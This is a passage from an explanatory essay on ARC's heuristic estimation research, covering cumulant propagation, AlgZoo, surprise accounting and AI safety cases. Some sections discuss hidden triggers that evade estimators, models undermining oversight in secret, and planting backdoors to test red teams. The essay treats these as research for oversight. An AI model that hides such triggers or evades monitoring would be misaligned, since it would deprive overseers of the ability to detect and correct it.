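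Whether $x$ is prime affects the chance that $x+2$ is prime. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 667,000. A random number has a two in three chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if $x$ is a prime above 3, the chance for $x+2$ is only one in two, which lowers the estimate to 500,000. The same correction for 5 lowers it to 469,000, and correcting for every prime gives 440,368. The actual number of pairs is 440,312.

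Each of these arguments is valid, but the first made the estimate worse, moving it from 24 per cent too low to 51 per cent too high. Ignoring even numbers and ignoring multiples of 3 had caused errors in opposite directions, which had partly cancelled. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not require every argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth. As a result, someone can push the estimate up or down by choosing which valid arguments to mention.

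An estimate can also be completely wrong and look just as good. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes $x$ for which $x+1$ is also prime, and it does so with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability 1 allowed for bad luck but not for a relation that nobody had noticed. Physicists took a similar risk with the cavity method's assumption of independence, and the reaction term corrects for one relation that naive mean-field theory overlooks. (This comparison is an inference. Christiano and colleagues take their other examples from subjects such as colliding billiard balls and cryptographic functions.)

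### What a heuristic estimator returns

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "not shown". A heuristic estimator would take a formal definition of a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and would always return a number. With no arguments, it would return a default guess. New arguments could raise or lower the number, so no single argument would settle the matter as a proof does.

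Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It returns the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that if someone proves a quantity is not negative, there is an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It gives the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments.
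- It presumes independence when no argument relates two quantities.

Reasonable-looking rules fail these tests. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, defined in ways too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns ½ for each, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so the true total is 1. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

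### Competing with random samples

*Competing with sampling* sets out a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, a calculation from the weights can always be at least as accurate in the same time.

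To state this more exactly, let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$ and a random context $c$. An estimator $G$ receives $\theta$, $c$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to that of $\theta$. It may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G-\mathbb{E}_xM_\theta(c,x))^2\big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_xM_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

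The right-hand side is the error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The same explanation has to work for many contexts, so it must describe how the network works. Without the context, it could simply state the answer.

The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Mike Winer, June 2026) gives a working rule against ever assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

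Winer illustrates the rule with another question about primes. Give each whole number up to $2^{30}$ the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and then estimate the average value. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers at random and their values add up to −40. Sampling gives an estimate of −0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the checked values were, which gives $-40/2^{30}$, or about $-4\times10^{-8}$. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about $3\times10^{-5}$ in size, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer than the sampling estimate.

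If most of the values had been −1 for a reason nobody knew, the presumption would have been wrong, and the sampler's estimate would have reflected this while the mechanistic estimator's would not. ARC's position is that in such a case some further argument can always be added to correct the estimate. Here the presumption has held up. Winer noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof that a mathematician named Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found in November. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first $N$ values grows hardly faster than $\sqrt N$, as a sum of coin tosses would. This is weaker than full independence, but it is enough for the estimate.

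### Half-spaces and random formulas

The first problem that ARC solved under this standard is to find the fraction of the sphere in $n$ dimensions that lies on the positive side of all of $k$ random directions. If each direction is a pattern multiplied by its required output, this fraction is the volume that Gardner calculated for the perceptron.

The two calculations are meant to be accurate in different ways. Gardner's formula gives the logarithm of the fraction, per dimension, for a typical set of patterns when $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. ARC wants the fraction itself, for the particular directions given, with an absolute error no larger than that of sampling.

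With five directions in 100 dimensions, the fraction averages $1/32$, or 0.031. But random directions are not exactly at right angles, and their dot products, which are about 0.1 in size, make the fraction vary by about 20 per cent from one set of directions to another. Ten thousand samples would give the fraction to within about 6 per cent, so an estimator that always returned 0.031 would be less accurate than sampling. ARC's method starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies it by the indicator functions of the half-spaces one at a time. After each multiplication it replaces the result with the best approximating polynomial of degree at most $d$, where $d$ is the largest integer for which $n^d$ is at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ (2 in this example). The linear part of that polynomial already captures most of the effect of the dot products.

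With 100 directions in 100 dimensions, the average fraction is $2^{-100}$. A million random points would almost certainly all miss the region, so an estimator that always returns zero does at least as well as sampling. Matching sampling is therefore trivial in this case, while Gardner's formula still indicates how small the fraction typically is. ARC's result thus neither proves nor tests Gardner's formula.

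ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to other problems whose answer is the average of a product of many random factors, such as finding the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the estimates match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors in the running time. They do less well for the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is computed like the determinant but with every sign positive. The 3-SAT result has no bearing on the satisfiability threshold. On average, only a fraction $6\times10^{-24}$ of all assignments satisfy a random formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, so an estimate of zero would again be good enough.

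### One layer of cumulant propagation

For neural networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a joint distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order $K$, from those of the previous layer.

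Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two ReLU units whose totals are $x_1$ and $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. Both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Each unit's output has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and a variance of $\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$, which can be found with simple integrals.

The covariance of the two outputs is a series in powers of the covariance of the totals. With $K=2$ the method keeps only the first term, which is the old covariance multiplied by the average slope of the ReLU for each unit:

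$$0.6\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.15.$$

The exact value is 0.180, and a second term would have given 0.179. In a wide random network the error is much smaller, because the covariance between two different units is about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the width. At a width of 256 the covariance is about 0.06, and the first term alone is off by 2 per cent.

If a unit in the next layer adds the two outputs, its total has mean 0.798 and estimated variance $0.341+0.341+2\times0.15=0.982$. A Gaussian total with this mean and variance would be negative a fifth of the time, and a second ReLU would set those negative values to zero, raising the mean to 0.916. The actual total is a sum of two ReLU outputs, so it is never negative, and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged with a mean of 0.798.

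The method works poorly for a layer of two units. But in a wide random layer, each weighted sum combines hundreds of outputs, with weights of both signs, so it is nearly Gaussian. Cumulants of order 3 and above then account for the remaining deviation from a Gaussian.

### Results for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses cumulant propagation for networks of width $n$ with fixed depth and independent Gaussian weights. Random sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, since one run takes about $n^2$ operations. The paper proves that a basic version of cumulant propagation is as fast, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the higher cumulants more compactly and takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon^2$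 is at most about $1/n^2$, so its advantage over sampling grows with the width.

These are theorems about a method that began as a heuristic, but they have limits. They cover only units that apply a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues think the theorems could be extended. They also don't give the width at which the advantage appears. And although the algorithm uses the weights of one particular network, the guarantee covers only the average error over all random draws of the weights, so the error on a few networks could be large.

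To see what happens at a realistic width, Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. They compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion random runs. For a given number of arithmetic operations, the faster version compares with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | No error, because the calculation is exact |
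| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once $K$ reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers $L$ as $(L/n)^K$. At $K=4$, going from 2 layers to 8 would multiply the error by 256, whereas the error of sampling does not depend on depth. The comparison also counts operations instead of seconds. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them.

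The results for rare events may matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the total exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, because that many runs usually include none. Cumulant propagation with $K=3$ had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000). It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

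This works because the rare event lies in the tail of a distribution that the cumulants describe well. It could fail for a network trained to respond to one secret input, because that rare behaviour would come from a few coordinated weights and might not show up in the low-order cumulants.

In June 2026 ARC invited the public to improve on these estimates, with later rounds offering at least $100,000 in prizes (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says ARC's own methods break down as depth grows. The first phase used networks with 256 units per layer and a depth of 32, according to *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator*, an entry posted under the user name skibidi toilet (2026). That entry and *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) both use cubature, which runs the network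 on a carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones. The second entry's mean squared error was 2.7 times lower than the random-sampling reference, or 4.2 times lower after credit for unused computation. These entries probably do not count as mechanistic in ARC's sense, because an average over well-chosen examples still relies on the network behaving similarly elsewhere.

### An error that width does not remove

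The success of cumulant propagation depends on how it handles cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, which is easy to get wrong. The simplest such cumulant is a unit's variance. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with an ablation, in which they removed this part of the method and measured the effect.

For two different units in a wide network, the first term of the covariance series is enough because their covariance is small. The series also gives the variance of a single unit, which is the unit's covariance with itself, but there the first term is not enough because the variance is not small at any width. For a ReLU unit whose total has variance 1, the first term gives $1\times\frac12\times\frac12=0.25$, while the correct value is 0.341. The full method therefore calculates the variance directly, as in the example above, and treats higher cumulants with repeated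 units in a similar way.

The mistake matters because the variances add up. Suppose the squared weights of a unit in the next layer sum to 2. The variances of the units below then contribute $2\times0.341=0.682$ to the variance of its total input, but only 0.5 with the shortcut. There are far more covariances between different units, but their contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel in a wide random network. If the total input has mean 0.5, its average after a ReLU is 0.638 with the correct variance and 0.600 with the wrong one. This difference of 0.038 is the same whether the layer has 256 units or a million.

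In the experiments, the mean squared error of the full method fell roughly as $1/n^K$ at large width. Without the special treatment, the error levelled off and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Adding more cumulants to the shortcut would not have helped enough, because the shortcut treated a large quantity as small. Wu and colleagues found the remedy by working out the size of each neglected term, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery to the decision to compete with sampling. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022 but had no benchmark then that would have exposed the problem.

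### What training changes

The method can ignore high-order cumulants when the weights are random, because the many small contributions to them don't systematically line up. Training, however, can select weights that make those contributions line up if that improves performance.

Suppose three signals inside a network are each +1 or −1, and the third is always the product of the first two. If all three have mean zero and every pair has covariance zero, a method that tracks only means and covariances will treat them as independent and estimate that all three are +1 one time in eight. The correct frequency is one in four. Tracking third-order cumulants would reveal the relation. But a relation among ten signals can be invisible below order ten, and a layer of 256 units contains about $3\times10^{17}$ groups of ten, so the estimator needs a way to identify which groups matter.

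ARC calls this extra information advice, and the explanation $\pi$ plays this role in the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* describes a first attempt on a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose first layer of weights is random and whose second is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work there. Instead, the advice contains the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. For a wide enough layer, ARC has shown that these coefficients fit within the permitted length, and it believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The remaining difficulty is computing the infinite sum that turns the coefficients into an average output. ARC can approximate this sum by brute force only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

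The other test uses complete trained networks that are extremely small. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three of them closely:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
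| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

One can derive the smallest network's error rate by hand. Its answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two output scores, which has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with coefficients that vary by region. The network errs only in two regions, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. In each region, this mismatch tilts the dividing line between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the network errs in the sliver between the tilted line and the correct one. The two slivers together make up $1/(2\pi\times2{,}048)$ of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

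The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this. Its 16 hidden units process the list one number at a time, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Several of the five calculate the largest number so far, leaving out a particular recent number. ARC used that idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and nobody has tracked the errors in the approximate description of the first five. ARC therefore understands part of the mechanism but still cannot calculate the network's accuracy from it. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

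In replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano confirmed that explaining the AlgZoo models was still out of reach. One commenter claims to have computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights, but has kept the code private. The reported figure agrees with a random-sampling estimate to all six digits. Sampling has its own error, so an exact match suggests that the calculation used the same samples.

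ARC's 2026 posts describe how it hopes to handle larger trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice each time training changes the weights. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones. The estimator could then treat whatever the advice leaves out as random. ARC knows that this version does not quite work, and Winer admits that ARC has not fully understood any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

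Winer also explains why ARC wants to observe training as well as study the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights could hide a computation in this way, no feasible analysis of the final weights would find it, but a record of how the weights came about might.

### Whether everything has a reason

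ARC's programme depends on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. The principle holds that if a computation has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is an explanation for it that is not much longer than a description of the computation. Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits without losing information.

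A circuit on 30 bits has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, about 1,024 of those inputs should give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about $e^{-1024}$. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that works for circuits of any size. For every circuit where none does, the program accepts some explanation of moderate length, but for 99 per cent of random circuits it accepts no explanation at all.

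An explanation can be weaker than a proof, because the program only has to identify some feature that random circuits rarely have, not confirm that the circuit has the property. The conjecture is unproved, and even if it were true it would not be enough for ARC's purposes, because an explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the principle even in mathematics. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the presumption of independence suggests the opposite. If we treat each pair of rows as independent, the expected number of such tables of size 100 is about $10^{-2430}$. Tables of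 that size do exist, because there is an algebraic construction for them, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument that covers every size.

Matolcsi's main objection concerns networks trained on real data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains why that man became president. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to accept some such facts as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to is useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to allow. He also worried that a search for the best explanation could waste effort rediscovering gravity when the model has learned only that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, not what connects them. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at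 roughly zero.

ARC's answer in 2026 is to separate the data from the computation. An estimator may learn facts about the world from samples, but given those facts, it must deduce what the network does. Winer argues that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way. This seems reasonable for most data, but less so for text that people write to mislead a model. ARC has not yet tested the separation on a model trained on real data. Christiano now also wants a single explanation that captures everything the network has learned and is about as long as the list of weights. The estimator would fill in unstructured detail only as it spends more time on a question. This removes the need to decide what deserves an explanation, but makes the goal more ambitious.

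Dmitry Vaintrob's objection was more basic. After about three months at ARC, he thought ARC was mixing two unrelated things, logic (which uses proofs) and statistics (which uses simple models that often fit). He has since withdrawn that criticism because of the no-coincidence conjecture. A circuit might always output zero because it checks cases of a true theorem, or because its last gates make a zero very likely. A full account of why circuits have surprising properties must cover both kinds of reason. He still expects cryptography and the limits of provability to defeat any fully general version. He also considers the twin-prime example misleading and would rather see ARC study particular systems in detail.

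ARC's recent work on random networks, half-spaces and AlgZoo models has moved in that direction. Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning so within 6 to 12 months.

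## What a safety case could use

Safety engineers routinely have to rely on arguments that fall short of proof. A British nuclear operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, a case should contain claims about safety, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The guide replaced two older ones, as ONR announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

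Suppose a bank wants a network to screen payments, and claims that it will let through fewer than one forged payment in a million. The evidence could be a test in which the network rejected all of ten million forged payments. The argument would be that future forgeries will resemble the tested ones, in which case the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in three million. A reviewer could rebut this by pointing to a kind of forgery that the tests left out. An explanation of how the network recognises forgeries could answer that rebuttal, if reviewers had grounds for believing the explanation.

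*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope of the case, meaning the conditions under which it holds. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe how a developer could review a case. The writer sends it to a red team, whose job is to find faults in it, and the red team either returns it or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Researchers at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also recommend looking for countercases, arguments that the system is unsafe. They point out that a red team's failure to find a fault is evidence only if the team was capable and had good reason to try. ONR expects operators to point out weaknesses, uncertainty and optimism in their own cases, but warns them against accumulating excessive pessimism.

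Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. In 2024 AISI thought capability tests were enough for the most severe risks, because models were not capable of such harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an argument based on these tests. Developers identify ways a model could cause harm, choose tasks that stand in for them, and measure how well the model performs. This argument weakens as models improve, and developers then need evidence about what a model would do as well as what it can do.

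### Interpretability in recent risk reports

Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models contain arguments of this second kind. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the first report, from October 2025, used no interpretability. Anthropic says that internal reviewers and the evaluator METR endorsed its risk estimate but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

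In its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used "exploratory" interpretability work to support the claim that the model could not undermine its own safety assessment. Other evidence for that claim included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of whether it recognises evaluations. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, also lists interpretability among the sources for the assessment itself, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document from the same month, uses exploratory interpretability together with evidence from evaluations. In these documents, interpretability plays a fairly small supporting role. A safety case that relied on an explanation of a network's weights would need a much better account of how accurate the explanation was.

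### A network with both a proof and an estimate

Proofs and heuristic explanations can be compared on a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. It reads $k$ whole numbers, each with 64 possible values, and has to output the largest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 of these networks with $k=4$ and worked out how they operate. The network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and then copies the number that gets the most.

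There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible sequences of four numbers. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent, but the computation required grows exponentially with the sequence length $k$. Gross and colleagues therefore used what they knew about the mechanism to write shorter proofs.

Their "cubic" proof relies on a property of this architecture. Each sequence of four numbers has a set of simpler versions with the same length, largest number and last number, but at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original sequence. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out does as much damage as possible.

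| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Errors allowed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 8 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 469 |
| Below cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 2,980 |
| Below cubic, one more part approximated | 2 million | 63.3% | 3,670 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what is left out | 2 million | 0.0003% | Nearly all |

All these proofs are valid, including the last one, which guarantees almost nothing. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, but it allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks make.

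Most of the loss comes from combining worst cases. In an example from Topos Institute slides (2024), one error term has a true size of about 1.8, but bounding the several matrices in its product one after another shows only that it is below about 97. Each step allows for the errors to line up in the most harmful way, although in the actual network they do not. Gross and colleagues could not find a short argument that rules this out, and they suspect that often there isn't one. ONR's warning about accumulated pessimism would apply here, even though every step is correct.

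Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimated such errors instead of bounding them. His network has the same architecture but reads ten different numbers, so the results are not directly comparable. He measured "soft" accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. His method follows the distribution of each internal quantity through the network, storing it as ten values, one for each tenth of the distribution. Where he had not worked out how two quantities were related, he presumed they were independent. For example, he treated the four terms that add up to each output score as independent.

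The estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the measured accuracy 0.99990. That is close for a three-second calculation, though it understates the error rate by a fifth. Wu then added random noise to all the weights in 100 copies of the network, and the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Overestimates are a problem for a safety case because they can lead someone to approve an unsafe system, whereas a valid proof cannot overstate accuracy. Storing more values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, which suggests that the coarse storage contributed to the overestimate.

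Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only average accuracy on evenly distributed sequences. It doesn't identify the sequences on which the network fails.

### Counting what an explanation leaves unexplained

An estimate can be close by luck, or because someone adjusted the explanation until it fitted. ARC proposes a measure that penalises both, called surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

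The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once you accept the explanation. Both are in bits. An event of probability $p$ counts as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads counts as one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs. Specifying OR rather than AND takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106.25$ bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

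The circuit also has two halves with related patterns of NOT gates. Noting this takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more, so the total falls only slightly, to 107.17 bits. Another 7 bits are enough to note that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. One half therefore always computes the opposite of the other, so joining them with an OR must give TRUE. This leaves nothing to explain, and the total falls to 23 bits.

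The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing this total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For AlgZoo's 10-parameter network, ARC counted about 40 bits. Of these, 22 came from two pairs of nearly equal coefficients, and training probably had to select for that agreement. Wu had not done the full accounting for his network, but he strongly suspected that the total for his explanation would exceed the amount of selection. So his estimate could be accurate to two parts in 100,000 without amounting to full understanding.

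A reviewer could use the measure to reject an explanation that is really a long list of special cases. However, the measure depends on which behaviour someone asks about. A hidden response to one input in a billion hardly changes a network's accuracy, so an explanation of the accuracy can leave it out with almost no penalty in bits.

### Three safeguards and a shared cause

Rare failures also make the presumption of independence more dangerous. Suppose a harmful output gets through only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails once in a million times. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

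$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

The Alignment Research Center uses almost the same example to show the value of understanding a system's structure. Estimating a probability of $10^{-18}$ by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but measuring the three rates separately would take only a few million.

Suppose some shared cause, such as an unusual input format that none of the safeguards can parse, defeats all three at once with probability $10^{-9}$. The true risk is then at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. Measuring each safeguard more carefully would hardly help reveal the shared cause, because it accounts for only a thousandth of each one's failures. Without assuming independence, the three measurements show only that the combined risk is at most one in a million.

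A better check is to look at cases where the first safeguard has already failed. The second would fail in one in a million of these cases if the two were independent, but it fails in at least one in a thousand when they share the cause. A collection of 3,000 failures of the first safeguard would then include about three joint failures, whereas under independence it would almost certainly include none. Collecting 3,000 failures by chance takes about three billion runs, but a red team can search for them deliberately and then try each one on the other safeguards. Failures found this way are not a random sample, so they can show that a shared cause exists but not how often it occurs.

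In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report divides misalignment into several kinds and treats the risk from each as a product of factors, including how likely the problem is and how likely Anthropic is to fail to stop the resulting harm. Many of the arguments that these factors are small assume that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. If they could, several factors would rise together, because Anthropic's failure to observe serious misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there was none, and its monitoring would be less likely to catch an attempt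 at harm. Anthropic states this assumption openly as its first claim, so reviewers at least know which assumption to challenge.

### Physics checks as tests for explanations

Physicists' predictions about spin glasses passed some kinds of check and failed others, and each kind suggests a test that reviewers could apply to an explanation of a neural network. Extending these checks to networks is an inference, since none of the physicists had safety cases in mind.

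Checking an explanation for impossible values takes almost no work. The negative entropy found in 1975 discredited a formula without any experiment, and the same kind of check can expose a wrong explanation of a network. If an explanation gives each of three signals a variance of 1 and each pair a covariance of −0.6, their sum would have a variance of $3-6\times0.6=-0.6$, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. Such a result proves that there is an error but doesn't show which step caused it. Most wrong answers are possible values, however, so passing this check is only weak evidence that an explanation is right.

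A second test measures the response to small changes. One version follows Wu and adds noise to the weights, then compares estimated and measured accuracy across many noisy copies of the network. This catches an estimate that was right by luck for a single network. The other version changes the assumptions. If an explanation treats two signals as independent, the test is to give them a covariance of 0.01 and recompute. If the effect doubles at every layer, it grows about a thousandfold in ten layers, and the assumption isn't safe. This version is closer to the de Almeida–Thouless test and has the same weakness, because an explanation can withstand every small change and still be wrong if a very different one is correct.

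So reviewers should also search for distant alternatives. They could ask a separate team to explain the same behaviour by a different mechanism, or to assume that the network contains a hidden trigger and look for it. This search can find alternatives that small changes don't reveal, but only those the team thinks of. Reviewers could measure the team's skill by planting triggers in copies of the network and counting how many the team finds. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes a related test, in which Anthropic trained a model to be misaligned in many settings and found the behaviour too obvious to miss. That result is reassuring about obvious misalignment, but it does not measure how well the searchers would detect subtle misalignment.

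A safety case could test the method behind an explanation on networks small enough to check exactly. A transformer that reads four numbers can be run on every input, so any estimate of its accuracy can be compared with the true value. The comparison would probably reveal a missing term or a wrong sign. But a method can succeed on small networks for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. For AlgZoo's 10-parameter network, ARC's researchers checked each region of inputs almost one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A false pattern can also fit the small cases, as the second pattern in Parisi's matching data did.

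A proven one-sided bound limits how wrong an estimate can be in one direction. For an average network in the four-number experiment, any estimate of accuracy below 95.3 per cent must be wrong. The bound cannot expose an estimate that is too high, which is the more dangerous error. A reviewer would need an upper bound on accuracy to catch that. A claim that the network is right nine times in ten needs only the existing bound, not an explanation, but that bound does not support a claim of one error in a million.

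Explainers should also register their predictions before anyone makes the measurement, with a number, a margin of error and the code. This prevents them from adjusting an explanation until it matches a known answer. The available tests must also be able to contradict the prediction. For example, a million runs without failure would be almost as likely at a failure rate of one in 100 million as at a predicted rate of one in a billion. Predicting something measurable, such as how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed, would be more useful. An explanation can still pass the test for the wrong reason, especially if a simpler explanation makes the same prediction.

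Finally, reviewers could ask for a second derivation with different assumptions. Two calculations that both multiply the failure rates of the three safeguards will give the same wrong answer, $10^{-18}$. Random sampling and an estimate from the weights make a better pair. Sampling assumes that the tested inputs represent the others, while the estimate assumes that the explainers overlooked no important structure in the weights. If the two disagreed, at least one assumption would have failed. Agreement is strong evidence about common behaviour, but the sample usually contains no information about rare failures.

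### Where the analogy is weak

Training selects weights for their effects, whereas the couplings of a spin glass come from a known random process. Contributions that cancel in a random network can therefore add up in a trained one. Physicists also studied selected objects, such as perceptron weights that fit a set of patterns, but their calculations described typical solutions and could miss the ones that algorithms find. This objection seems right about success rates. Physicists were often correct to ignore weak correlations among random couplings, but that is little evidence of how often it is safe to ignore them among trained weights. The objection applies less to the tests, because none of them requires random weights. They still need to be run on trained networks, since a method that passes on random ones may have relied on the randomness.

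Most of the physics predictions also concern typical behaviour, while a safety case is often about rare events. An accurate theory of the typical deployment would miss a disaster that happens in one deployment in 10,000, just as a quenched average does not capture exceptional samples.

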